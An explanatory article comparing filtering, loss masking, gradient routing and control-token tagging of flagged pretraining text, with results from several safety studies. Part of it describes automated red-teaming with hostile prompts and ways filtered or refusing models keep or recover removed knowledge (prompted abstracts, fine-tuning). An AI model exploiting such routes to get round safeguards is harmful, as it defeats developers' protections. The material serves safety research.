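# Filtering or tagging flagged pretraining text: what each does to a language model's behaviour and knowledge

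## What can be done with flagged pretraining text

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, an ability it learns from a corpus, which is a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. Some of that writing is abusive, private, wrong or dangerous. A developer who can find the unwanted text can delete it before training, which is called filtering, or keep it with a marker that gives its kind, which is called tagging. Several other methods fall between these two. The choice affects both what the finished model writes and what it has learned. These effects are separate, and the second is sometimes more important.

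### How a model learns from a corpus

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes three stages of language model training: pretraining on a corpus of text, instruction tuning on examples of requests with good responses, and a final stage that uses people's preferences between pairs of answers. Filtering and tagging change the pretraining stage, where the model picks up most of its knowledge of language and the world.

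Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that comes next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" as an example. The model predicts what follows "Mary", the program checks the prediction against "had" and adjusts the model, and then the model predicts what follows "Mary had". Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer.

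The measure of a bad guess is the loss. For one token it is

loss = −log p(the correct next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gives "lamb" a probability of 0.5, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 0.69. If it gives "lamb" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program averages these losses over a batch of text and then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which a large model has billions. To know which way to change them it computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the opposite direction:

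new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

After enough training steps, the model predicts its corpus well. Pretraining does not distinguish good text from bad. According to CSET, a model that has just finished pretraining will mirror the internet text it learned from, including hate speech and dangerous information.

Each token in the corpus is both a target and context. As a target, it is something the model learns to predict, so it contributes to the loss and gradient. As context, it is part of the input the model uses to predict later tokens. Most of the methods between filtering and tagging work by changing one of these roles while leaving the other alone.

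### How a classifier produces flagged text

Modern corpora are too large to read by hand. Dolma, an open English corpus, contains three trillion tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Developers therefore rely on automatic rules and classifiers. A rule may be as crude as a list of forbidden words. A classifier is usually a small model that scores each document, sentence or token, for example with the estimated probability that it belongs to an unwanted category.

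When a filter scores text, someone has to choose a threshold above which the text is flagged. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four widely used pretraining filters. One, a lexicon of sexual vocabulary, flags a sentence outright, while two of the classifiers return continuous scores, which the audit converted into yes-or-no decisions using each classifier's default threshold. Developers can also use a word list and a classifier in sequence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a keyword search, which takes little compute, over every document, and in the two-stage version of their filter they passed only the suspicious documents to a classifier.

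Wherever the threshold sits, there will be mistakes. A false negative is unwanted text that the classifier misses. A false positive is harmless text that it flags. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 50 are unwanted, and consider what two thresholds might do (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Documents flagged | Unwanted documents among them | False negatives | False positives |
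|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 48 | 2 | 72 |

At the lower threshold, the classifier catches 96% of unwanted documents (its recall), compared with 80% at the higher one. But only 40% of the documents it flags are actually unwanted (its precision), compared with 67%. Changing the threshold improves one measure and worsens the other, so improving both requires a better classifier. False positives also affect some writers more than others. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English.

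How much text developers flag depends on which errors they most want to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models to be ignorant of biological-weapons topics, so they deliberately flagged too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mostly used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall.

The forget set is the text whose content the developer wants the model not to learn, and the retain set is the text whose content it should learn. The terms come from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove something from a model after training. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines them formally: if D is the whole training set and F is the forget set, the retain set is everything else, D \ F. In practice nobody has a perfect list of F. Flagged text is the classifier's estimate of F, which can wrongly include text from the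 retain set or miss text from the forget set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this uncertainty by sorting the corpus into three groups, with a middle group for text that the classifier is unsure about.

### The options, from most exclusion to least

Take a short invented passage from a travel site:

> The ferry to the island leaves at nine. Tell a nervous customer that one seat is left and he will pay double. The crossing takes forty minutes.

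Suppose the unwanted category is advice on manipulating people, and only the middle sentence of a page contains it. A token-level or sentence-level classifier flags that sentence, while a document-level classifier flags the whole page.

| Treatment | What the model reads during training | What it learns from the middle sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the document | Nothing | Nothing, and it loses the ferry times too |
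| Delete the flagged tokens | The ferry to the island leaves at nine. The crossing takes forty minutes. | Nothing |
| Replace the flagged tokens | The ferry to the island leaves at nine. ■ ■ ■ ■ The crossing takes forty minutes. (In practice, one blank for each hidden token.) | Only that something stood there |
| Mask the loss | The whole passage | No practice in predicting it, but it still serves as context for the last sentence |
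| Route the gradients | The whole passage | Everything, but the lesson goes into reserved weights that the developer later switches off |
| Tag | The whole passage, with a marker for "manipulative" before the middle sentence and a marker for "ordinary" before the others | Everything, in association with the marker |
| Leave alone | The whole passage | Everything |

Developers already combine the methods in the table's upper rows. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) filtered out sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal details from the rest. Scrubbing suits personal details better than filtering does, because removing a whole page over one phone number would also lose the rest of its text.

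Replacement and loss masking both work on single tokens, and Rathi and Radford tried each. Masking keeps the context coherent, so the model never has to predict text from a passage with gaps in it. However, the model still processes the flagged words and may form some internal representation of them to predict what follows. Replacement prevents this by removing the words, but it leaves gaps in the context.

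Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), controls which part of the network each piece of text may change. In the version that Shilov and colleagues built, the training program computes the gradient for a flagged example as usual, then sets it to zero for every weight outside a reserved portion of the network. The knowledge still enters the network, but most of it should end up in the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero when training ends.

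Tagging keeps all the text in the corpus and trains the model on all of it, but adds control tokens, which are special vocabulary items, to mark different kinds of text. Through ordinary next-token training, the model learns what sort of text tends to follow each token. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used one token for good text and one for bad, then prompted the trained model with the good one. *Steerable by Design* (2026) replaces the pair with a large vocabulary of features that describe the text to come.

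If a developer leaves the flagged text unchanged, any correction has to come from later stages of training. *DETER* (2026) goes further than removal by combining filtering with suppression during pretraining. Filtering removes the signal that would teach the unwanted material, and suppression adds a gradient that pushes against learning it. Suppression needs examples of the unwanted text, so a developer who uses it cannot discard all the flagged documents.

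### Behaviour and latent knowledge

A model's behaviour and its latent knowledge can change independently. Its behaviour is what it produces by default in ordinary use. Its latent knowledge is what it has learned and could use under some prompt or after slight further training, even if it never does.

A formula in *Steerable by Design* helps to show how. Imagine a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without source labels has to infer from the context which one it is reading, and its prediction is a weighted average:

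p(next token) = Σ over sources of p(next token, given the source) × p(source, given the context)

Now put ordinary and manipulative travel advice in place of the two sites, and give the model the prompt "Tell a nervous customer that". Say that in manipulative text the continuation "one seat is left" has a probability of 60%, that in ordinary text it has 2%, and that from the prompt alone the model puts the chance of manipulative text at 30%. The unlabelled prediction is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 19%. If the developer now supplies a marker for ordinary text, the figure drops to 2%. The behaviour is much better. But the 60% is still there, because the model knows exactly as much about pressuring a customer as it did before, and a user who supplies the other marker will get it. Removing the passage and others like it works on the 60% itself. (A real network does not store these numbers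 in separate places, so the picture is a simplification, and how cleanly a marker separates the two kinds of text is a question for experiment.)

Similarly, a developer can train a model to refuse, answering "I don't know" to every question about viruses, without removing anything it has learned about them. Cloud and colleagues draw this distinction when they ask for models that lack the internal mechanisms for a task, "as opposed to merely performing poorly" on it. Refusal also makes simple tests unreliable. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on an unauthorized dataset of mathematical reasoning. If a test only checks whether the model still answers questions from that dataset, a model that refuses them will pass, even if the skill it gained from them carries over to mathematics in general.

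Deleting particular pieces of data cannot remove an idea that the model can assemble from what is left. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from a training set and still get a model whose output resembles Spiderman, because models generalise beyond the items they have seen.

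If a model's output is a poor guide to what it knows, one alternative is to measure how much further training on the forget domain it needs to perform as well as a model that was trained on all the data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the ideal as removal so complete that restoring a capability takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. By that standard, a model that recovers after a few examples still had knowledge that its output didn't show, and one that needs extensive training probably lacked it.

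### Two goals

These definitions separate two goals a developer might have for flagged text. The first is better output. The model should not insult its users or write sloppy code, but knowing what insults and sloppy code look like does no harm and may even help. Korbak and colleagues had this goal, and they kept the bad text so that the model could learn from it without imitating it. The second goal is for the model not to have the knowledge at all. This matters to a developer who plans to publish a model's weights, because good default behaviour gives little protection if anyone can retrain the model and undo that behaviour in an afternoon.

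Bogen and colleagues draw much the same distinction between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and they warn that people who treat the two as interchangeable will misjudge what a method can do. They also report that researchers often call retraining from scratch without the offending data the "gold standard" of removal. Filtering before pretraining does this in advance and takes far less compute than training twice, but it excludes only the text that the classifier caught.

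The strictest case of the second goal is the human-blind model, which is designed to lack knowledge of human psychology and behaviour and, in some versions, of itself. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, uses "human models" for whatever an AI system learns about people's values from their statements, choices and approval, and for models of other aspects of human thought and conduct. It gives reasons for caution about designs that depend on them. One hope is that a system ignorant of people would be worse at manipulating them. Good default behaviour is not enough for this goal, because a model that discusses human motives only after the right control token has still learned about them. The forget set is also unusually hard to define. A developer worried about pathogens can at least look for text about pathogens, whereas people write about people nearly everywhere,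 including in novels, court judgments and the comments under recipes.

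## Removing flagged documents

Companies that filter whole documents out of their training data tend to give few details of the process. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, mentions detection tailored to individual harms only as a plan for future models. *Deep Ignorance* describes filtering in much more detail. For that paper, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights each, one on an unfiltered corpus of about 550 billion tokens and the others on filtered versions of it.

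### Building the filter

Building a filter requires a target and, in practice, examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues targeted "proxy" knowledge rather than real weapons information. By this they meant harmless facts about virology, gene editing and similar subjects that someone would need before doing anything dangerous. The public benchmark WMDP-Bio tests this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its creators also supply 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology.

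The team next built a blocklist for the keyword search. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then checked that each one related to biological risk. The team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which removed words common to all of biology. That left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "canarypox virus". A document with fewer than two of these terms entered the corpus without further checks. This cleared 91.58% of documents in the main training phase and 90.64% in the final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens and had more academic text and more questions with answers.

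The remaining documents went to the classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Scientific papers alone would have made poor training material, because the same facts can appear on the web in other forms, such as a lecture or an exam. So the team used a language model to rewrite papers in those forms, and used Llama to label about 75,000 ordinary web documents that contained blocked terms. The classifier scored long documents in chunks and excluded the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

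O'Brien and colleagues set that threshold at 0.0105, so a score of about 1% on any part of a document was enough to remove all of it. This removed about 5% of documents in the final phase, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%. The removed documents included a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code.

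In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate harmful examples by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They then compared several kinds of classifier on these examples using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what to flag, scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for this task scored 0.94, and they used it to scan the corpus because Sonnet was too expensive to run over all of it.

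Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet. It should have worked best, but models trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on the unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Sonnet had done well. A good score on test documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work, and finding out requires training a model on the filtered data.

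### Replacing the text and training a twin

Deleting documents leaves a smaller corpus with a different mix of subjects, so a model might do worse simply because it was trained on less text, or less science. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filtered models slightly past one full pass through the data, so that these models were also trained on 550 billion tokens. When O'Brien's team used the classifier in the final phase, they also replaced the deleted documents with ones that contained blocked terms but that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same.

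Filtering takes far less computation than training. Each full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 H100 processors, while the most computationally demanding version of the filter, including the work of building it, added 0.83% to the computation. The filtered models had the same size and settings as the unfiltered one, so any difference between them, apart from random variation, comes from the data. Without a matching unfiltered model, a low score on the targeted knowledge could just mean that the model is weak.

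A developer who wants several models with different gaps in their knowledge needs a separate training run for each, so the computation required rises quickly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) counted five times the computation for five versions.

### What the filters changed

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, though random guessing among the four options should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other language models could all answer correctly from the options alone. They also made a "cloze" version, which tests each option separately as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one as the model's answer.

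| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU (academic subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

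Since guessing already earns 25%, the raw percentages understate the effect. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a relative score:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

For the third row of the table, the formula gives 0.50 for multiple choice and 0.16 for cloze, so the filter removed half of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test and most of it on the cloze test. The results probably differ because the multiple-choice options still give away clues, even after the worst questions were removed.

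The filtered models might also have done badly because their training data contained fewer exam-style questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points, and the gap remained.

The models probably lost little or no general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows are not evidence that filtering improves a model, because most of the increase comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and scores on that test also rose by eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice practice. Having removed nearly a tenth of their documents with so little harm, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

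The effect at Anthropic was smaller. With the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a relative score of 0.67, with no significant drop on any test of harmless ability. The fall is well outside the 0.4-point margin of error on each figure. But the unfiltered model scored not far above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove.

In both experiments, the filter and the final test drew on the same material, an advantage that other projects may lack. *Deep Ignorance* built its blocklist from proxy papers that include the sources of the WMDP-Bio questions, and Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions to compare their classifiers. A developer without a ready-made collection of papers and questions on the target topic would probably build a worse filter and have more trouble noticing its weaknesses.

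### Larger models

The evidence so far suggests that larger models don't make up for what a filter removes, even though they learn more from the same text. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text and measured the effect as a slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the slowdown grew with model size and reached about 30 for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights. Removing single tokens had a far greater effect.

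Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the excluded subjects, which included cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and stayed small on everything else. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns the general structure of language, which it can learn from any text, whereas a larger model has already learned that structure, so more of its progress on nuclear physics comes from text about nuclear physics, which the filter removes. They have not checked whether the trend continues in models as large as the leading commercial ones.

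### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering affects what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers, then tested their models on the questions with and without the abstract. They report that a filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. A model that can search the web is in much the same position as one given the abstract.

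Circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, reduced the models' ability to use information in the prompt. Models trained this way did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. However, the protection failed when a model was both fine-tuned on the proxy papers and given the abstract.

A model can also learn something about the removed text from the text that remains in the corpus. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early language model, trained on documents selected to be in English, yet its developers could still get basic French out of it. The model had learned from French phrases inside English pages. A filter that classifies whole documents will either miss such phrases or remove them only by discarding a lot of English.

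A filtered model can also learn about a removed subject from related ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with and without viral proteins. One of their tests was to predict how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (with a wide margin of error) and 99% as much on other proteins. So perhaps a third of the improvement on viral proteins did not require viral data.

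The damage also varied by virus family. In the largest model, filtering cut the correlation between predicted and measured effects by 0.34 for retroviruses but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from this filter. Maiwald and colleagues also tried a wider filter that removed the viral proteins and their close relatives. The equivalent in a text corpus would be deleting neighbouring subjects along with the target.

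A model can infer a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distances between a place called "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and name a typical food there, without writing out any reasoning. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated hidden facts. The task was also easier than recovering removed knowledge would be, since the model already knew about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. Still, a filter that looks for explicit statements would have found nothing to flag, which is a particular problem for anyone building a human-blind model.

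### The argument for no filter at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that filtering becomes counterproductive as computing power grows. They measure the value of a dataset D by the best result anyone could get from it at any expense:

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and numbers of training steps N

Mohri and colleagues took random samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters, which remove text that is repetitive, not in English or otherwise of low quality. RefinedWeb keeps 13% of the tokens, and DCLM-Baseline about 2%. With the smallest models, most of the filtered datasets gave better results than the raw sample. But with models of 330 million weights or more, and enough passes through the data, the raw sample gave better results than all five. Even documents with their words in random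 order improved the larger models. The researchers suggest this is because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

They conclude that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter". For the 240 trillion tokens in their full copy of Common Crawl, they project that training on the raw text would overtake training on RefinedWeb at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the projection could be well off. Until training runs reach that scale, they expect quality filters to remain useful.

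This isn't evidence against filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which have a different purpose. Mohri and colleagues ask which data produces the lowest loss on general text, and they count anything a model learns as a gain. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject is willing to give up some of that gain. Their result does suggest that a large enough model would have learned something useful from the deleted documents. It should miss only a modest amount, given that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase, while RefinedWeb discards 87% of tokens. The result with shuffled documents is a bigger worry for anyone filtering out knowledge. If a large model can learn from pages of scrambled words, it can probably learn from the few intact pages that a classifier misses.

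## Keeping flagged text under control tokens

Conditional training keeps the text that filtering would discard and marks it with control tokens. Korbak and colleagues adopted the method because they expected filtering to leave developers short of good data and thought less varied training text would make models less robust.

### Conditional training step by step

The developer first splits each document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code, and gives each segment a misalignment score. For offensive language, this score is the probability that a sentence is toxic, as estimated by a classifier called Detoxify. Korbak and colleagues use the negative of this score, which they call a reward.

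The researchers set the toxicity threshold at 0.00056, so a sentence with a 0.1% chance of being toxic counted as bad, and only about 5% of sentences counted as good. As a result, the bad token preceded a great deal of harmless text. For personal information and code style, they set the threshold at zero, so one detected phone number or one style error made a segment bad. They chose these values by training models with several thresholds and comparing both the output and the models' general ability.

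The developer then inserts a good or bad token before every segment. Earlier work usually put one token at the start of a document, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking each segment worked substantially better. They left a random 1% of sentences without a token so that the model would get some training on plain text. Omitting these tokens slightly improved general ability and had almost no effect on behaviour.

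Training itself doesn't change. The control tokens are part of the text, so the model learns to predict them too. At the end of each sentence, it therefore estimates whether the next one will be good or bad.

To generate text, the developer supplies the good token and the model continues from it. A model that has learned to predict control tokens can also produce them. If it produced a bad token partway through an answer, the rest of the answer would probably resemble the flagged text. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation. For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each new line, and deleted those tokens afterwards.

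Blocking both control tokens means that only the first sentence of the output has one in front of it, whereas nearly every sentence in training did. The samples in these experiments were at most 128 tokens long, so they show little about whether the influence of a single good token would last through a long document.

Control tokens were in use before they were applied to safety. *Steerable by Design* recounts that CTRL, a 2019 language model, used control codes drawn from the natural structure of web data, such as a text's web address or the Reddit forum it came from. Korbak and colleagues compare their method to the decision transformer, a 2021 system from reinforcement learning, the field that trains programs to act using rewards. The decision transformer learns from records of rewards, situations and actions, including poor actions. When using it, the operator specifies a high reward,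 which plays the same role as the good token, and the model produces an action that would fit that reward.

### Two objectives side by side

Standard pretraining maximises log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to a document x, which amounts to minimising the total loss. Suppose x consists of segments x₁ to xₙ, R is the reward and t is the threshold. The two methods change the objective as follows:

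filtering: log p(x) if the average of R(x₁), …, R(xₙ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

conditional training: log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ), where cᵢ is the good token if R(xᵢ) ≥ t and the bad token otherwise

Suppose the three sentences in the earlier ferry passage have misalignment scores of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.02, which average 0.31. A filter that rejects documents scoring above 0.2 would remove the whole page from training, including the departure time. Conditional training uses all three sentences. For the middle one, each gradient step makes "one seat is left" more probable after a bad token.

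The objective has no term that directly lowers the flagged sentence's probability after a good token. That probability falls only because the model trains on other sentences in that position, and the probabilities must add up to one. Conditional training therefore relies on the model learning to distinguish the two tokens, and it still trains the model to predict the flagged sentence.

Korbak and colleagues compared five objectives that use feedback, with ordinary pretraining as the baseline:

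| Objective | Treatment of bad text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop the document if its average score is bad |
| Conditional training | Train on the segment after a bad token |
| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of each token in the segment |
| Reward-weighted regression | Train on the segment, but multiply its contribution by exp(R/β), which shrinks as the reward R falls |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Do the same, but base the weight on how far the reward exceeds the model's own estimate of it |

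Here β controls how strongly the reward affects the weight. The models trained on filtered data used the same number of training tokens as the others, so their training went through the remaining documents several times.

### The first comparison

The models had 124 million weights, the same size as the smallest GPT-2 and more than fifty times smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues gave them three tasks: avoiding offensive language, not revealing personal information, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the language's standard style guide. The first two tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files. A detector called Scrubadub counted personal information such as email addresses and names, and a style checker counted PEP8 violations.

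The researchers measured behaviour on 4,096 short samples from each model, generated with no prompt except the good token for models that used one. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained one, a reduction of about 92%. Scores under conditional training and under filtering were both still falling when training ended, so more data might have reduced them further.

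Detoxify scored both the training text and the samples. If it misses some kind of insult, the model will have learned to produce that kind of insult after good tokens, and the test will miss it too. The drop from 0.0141 to 0.0011 shows that the model learned the classifier's distinction very well, but not how closely that distinction matches what people find offensive.

The researchers used a rough measure of general ability: how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, on text GPT-3 wrote. For code, they used a version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Conditional training was the only feedback method that no other beat on both behaviour and ability in any of the three tasks. The two weighted methods improved behaviour only slightly and reduced ability considerably. Unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity but did little for the other two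 tasks.

Filtering came first or second on behaviour in every task and produced the fewest style errors in code. On personal information and code, however, it reduced general ability more than any other method did, by the GPT-3 and Codex measure. It did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where it was the only feedback method to match the standard model on the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. One possible reason is that a style error on one line can depend on earlier lines, which makes a separate label for each line less informative.

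### Prompts that provoke bad output

A model that behaves well without a prompt may still behave badly when given a hostile one. Korbak and colleagues simulated an attacker with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They gave it four prompts that had already worked fairly well and had it write twenty more. They scored the target model's replies, added the new prompts to the pool, and repeated this for ten rounds. The conditionally trained models received the good token before each hostile prompt.

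Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust to attack. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models' scores on toxicity and personal information were as low as a tenth of the standard models' scores. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method for toxicity, but the least robust for personal information. The scores of every feedback-trained model were still rising at the tenth round, so more rounds of attack would have raised them further.

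Results for the most effective individual prompts are more mixed. For toxicity, the best prompt against the standard model produced replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. For personal information, the conditionally trained model did worse, with 0.058 detected items per character against 0.036 for the standard model. The best prompt against the conditionally trained model was a list of numbered email addresses, which the model presumably continued. It also did worse on code, at 0.71 against 0.41, though that score also counted errors in the prompt itself. These are extreme values from a random search, so the exact differences mean little, but they suggest that a good token at the start can lose its influence when everything after it looks like bad text.

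### Tagging from the start or at the end

Korbak and colleagues tested whether tagging a whole corpus is worth the extra work compared with tagging a small dataset for fine-tuning. They took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and trained them on the remaining data with each feedback objective. Neither group scored as well as models that used conditional training throughout. On personal information, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth.

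The difference was larger when the models were attacked with hostile prompts. The model trained with tags from the start took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-tagged model reached after one. Korbak and colleagues concluded that learning good behaviour from the outset is better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it.

Part of the difference may come from adding new tokens late. When the researchers added the two control tokens to a partly trained model, both its behaviour and its ability got worse for about the first 100 million tokens. The shorter fine-tuning runs lasted only about 300 million tokens, so recovery took up about a third of each. On the other hand, even those runs used 10% of the training budget, far more than developers usually devote to fine-tuning. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, the method most companies used to train on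 human feedback, but left it out because their results were not competitive. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how a well-tuned version of that method would perform.

### What the capability tests measured

If conditional training lets a model learn from flagged text, the model should do better than one that never saw the text. Korbak and colleagues looked for this with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on eight of the tasks separately and averaged the results:

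| Pretraining objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4 on GLUE after the same fine-tuning, so GLUE scores do reflect what models gain from pretraining. Conditional training kept almost all of that gain. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate than the standard ones.

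However, filtering kept almost all of it too. Filtering and conditional training differ by about a point or less, while repeated fine-tuning runs typically varied by half a point to a point. A model can evidently do well on GLUE without seeing the flagged documents, so a good score is no evidence that it learned what was in them. None of the tests measured knowledge of the flagged material itself. The comparison with GPT-3 doesn't show whether the model learned this material either, because the researchers calculated it with the good token in place.

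These tests help a developer judge whether tagging will damage a model, and they support the claim that it does little harm to prose and somewhat more to code. They don't measure latent knowledge, which would have required testing how well each model predicts flagged text, both after a bad token and after some further training.

### Early use in larger models

Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, within months of Korbak and colleagues' paper on conditional training. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results on toxicity with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. If that holds for other models, a developer could label only part of the corpus.

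In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, written for the open-dataset organisation LAION, Rallio (2023) proposed replacing the good and bad tokens with readable descriptions. Each training example would start with tags and a short synopsis, much as fan-fiction sites label their stories. The project fine-tuned existing models with 3, 7 and 20 billion weights on such examples. In a small demonstration, one set of labels made a model act as a helpful chatbot, and another set made the same model very unhelpful. Rallio presented this as a benefit because users could choose the behaviour they wanted and auditors could read the labels.

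### A warning token inside the text

Later work instead used control tokens as warnings that the model learns to predict. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a single token meaning "potentially unsafe content" through harmful passages in a corpus for models with 1.7 billion weights. They used no matching token for safe text.

The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 to find harmful passages. They used two classifiers, a general language model given written instructions and a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Each text received the higher of the two scores, because the researchers were more concerned about missing harmful text than about flagging harmless text. They then inserted the warning token at random positions in each flagged passage, at a rate of 5%, or about 50 warnings per 1,000 tokens. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave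 the safest models.

Korbak's tokens come before a sentence and help the model predict it. The warning token can appear anywhere in a harmful passage, so the model has to predict it from the preceding text. The probability the model gives to the warning at any point in its own output is therefore an estimate of whether the text so far is harmful, which the developer can use to detect harmful output.

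Safe Beam Search uses this detector during generation. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, extends each one with its most probable next tokens, and retains the most probable results. The version by Maini and colleagues adds a check at every step:

1. Extend each beam with its most probable next tokens to form a set of candidates.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
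3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the most probable ones and repeat.

Suppose the ferry model has room for two beams and has to continue "Tell a nervous customer that" (the numbers are invented, and a real search would add one token at a time):

| Candidate continuation | Probability | Probability of a warning next |
|---|---|---|
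| one seat is left | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| the price goes up at noon | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| the crossing is usually calm | 0.20 | 0.02 |
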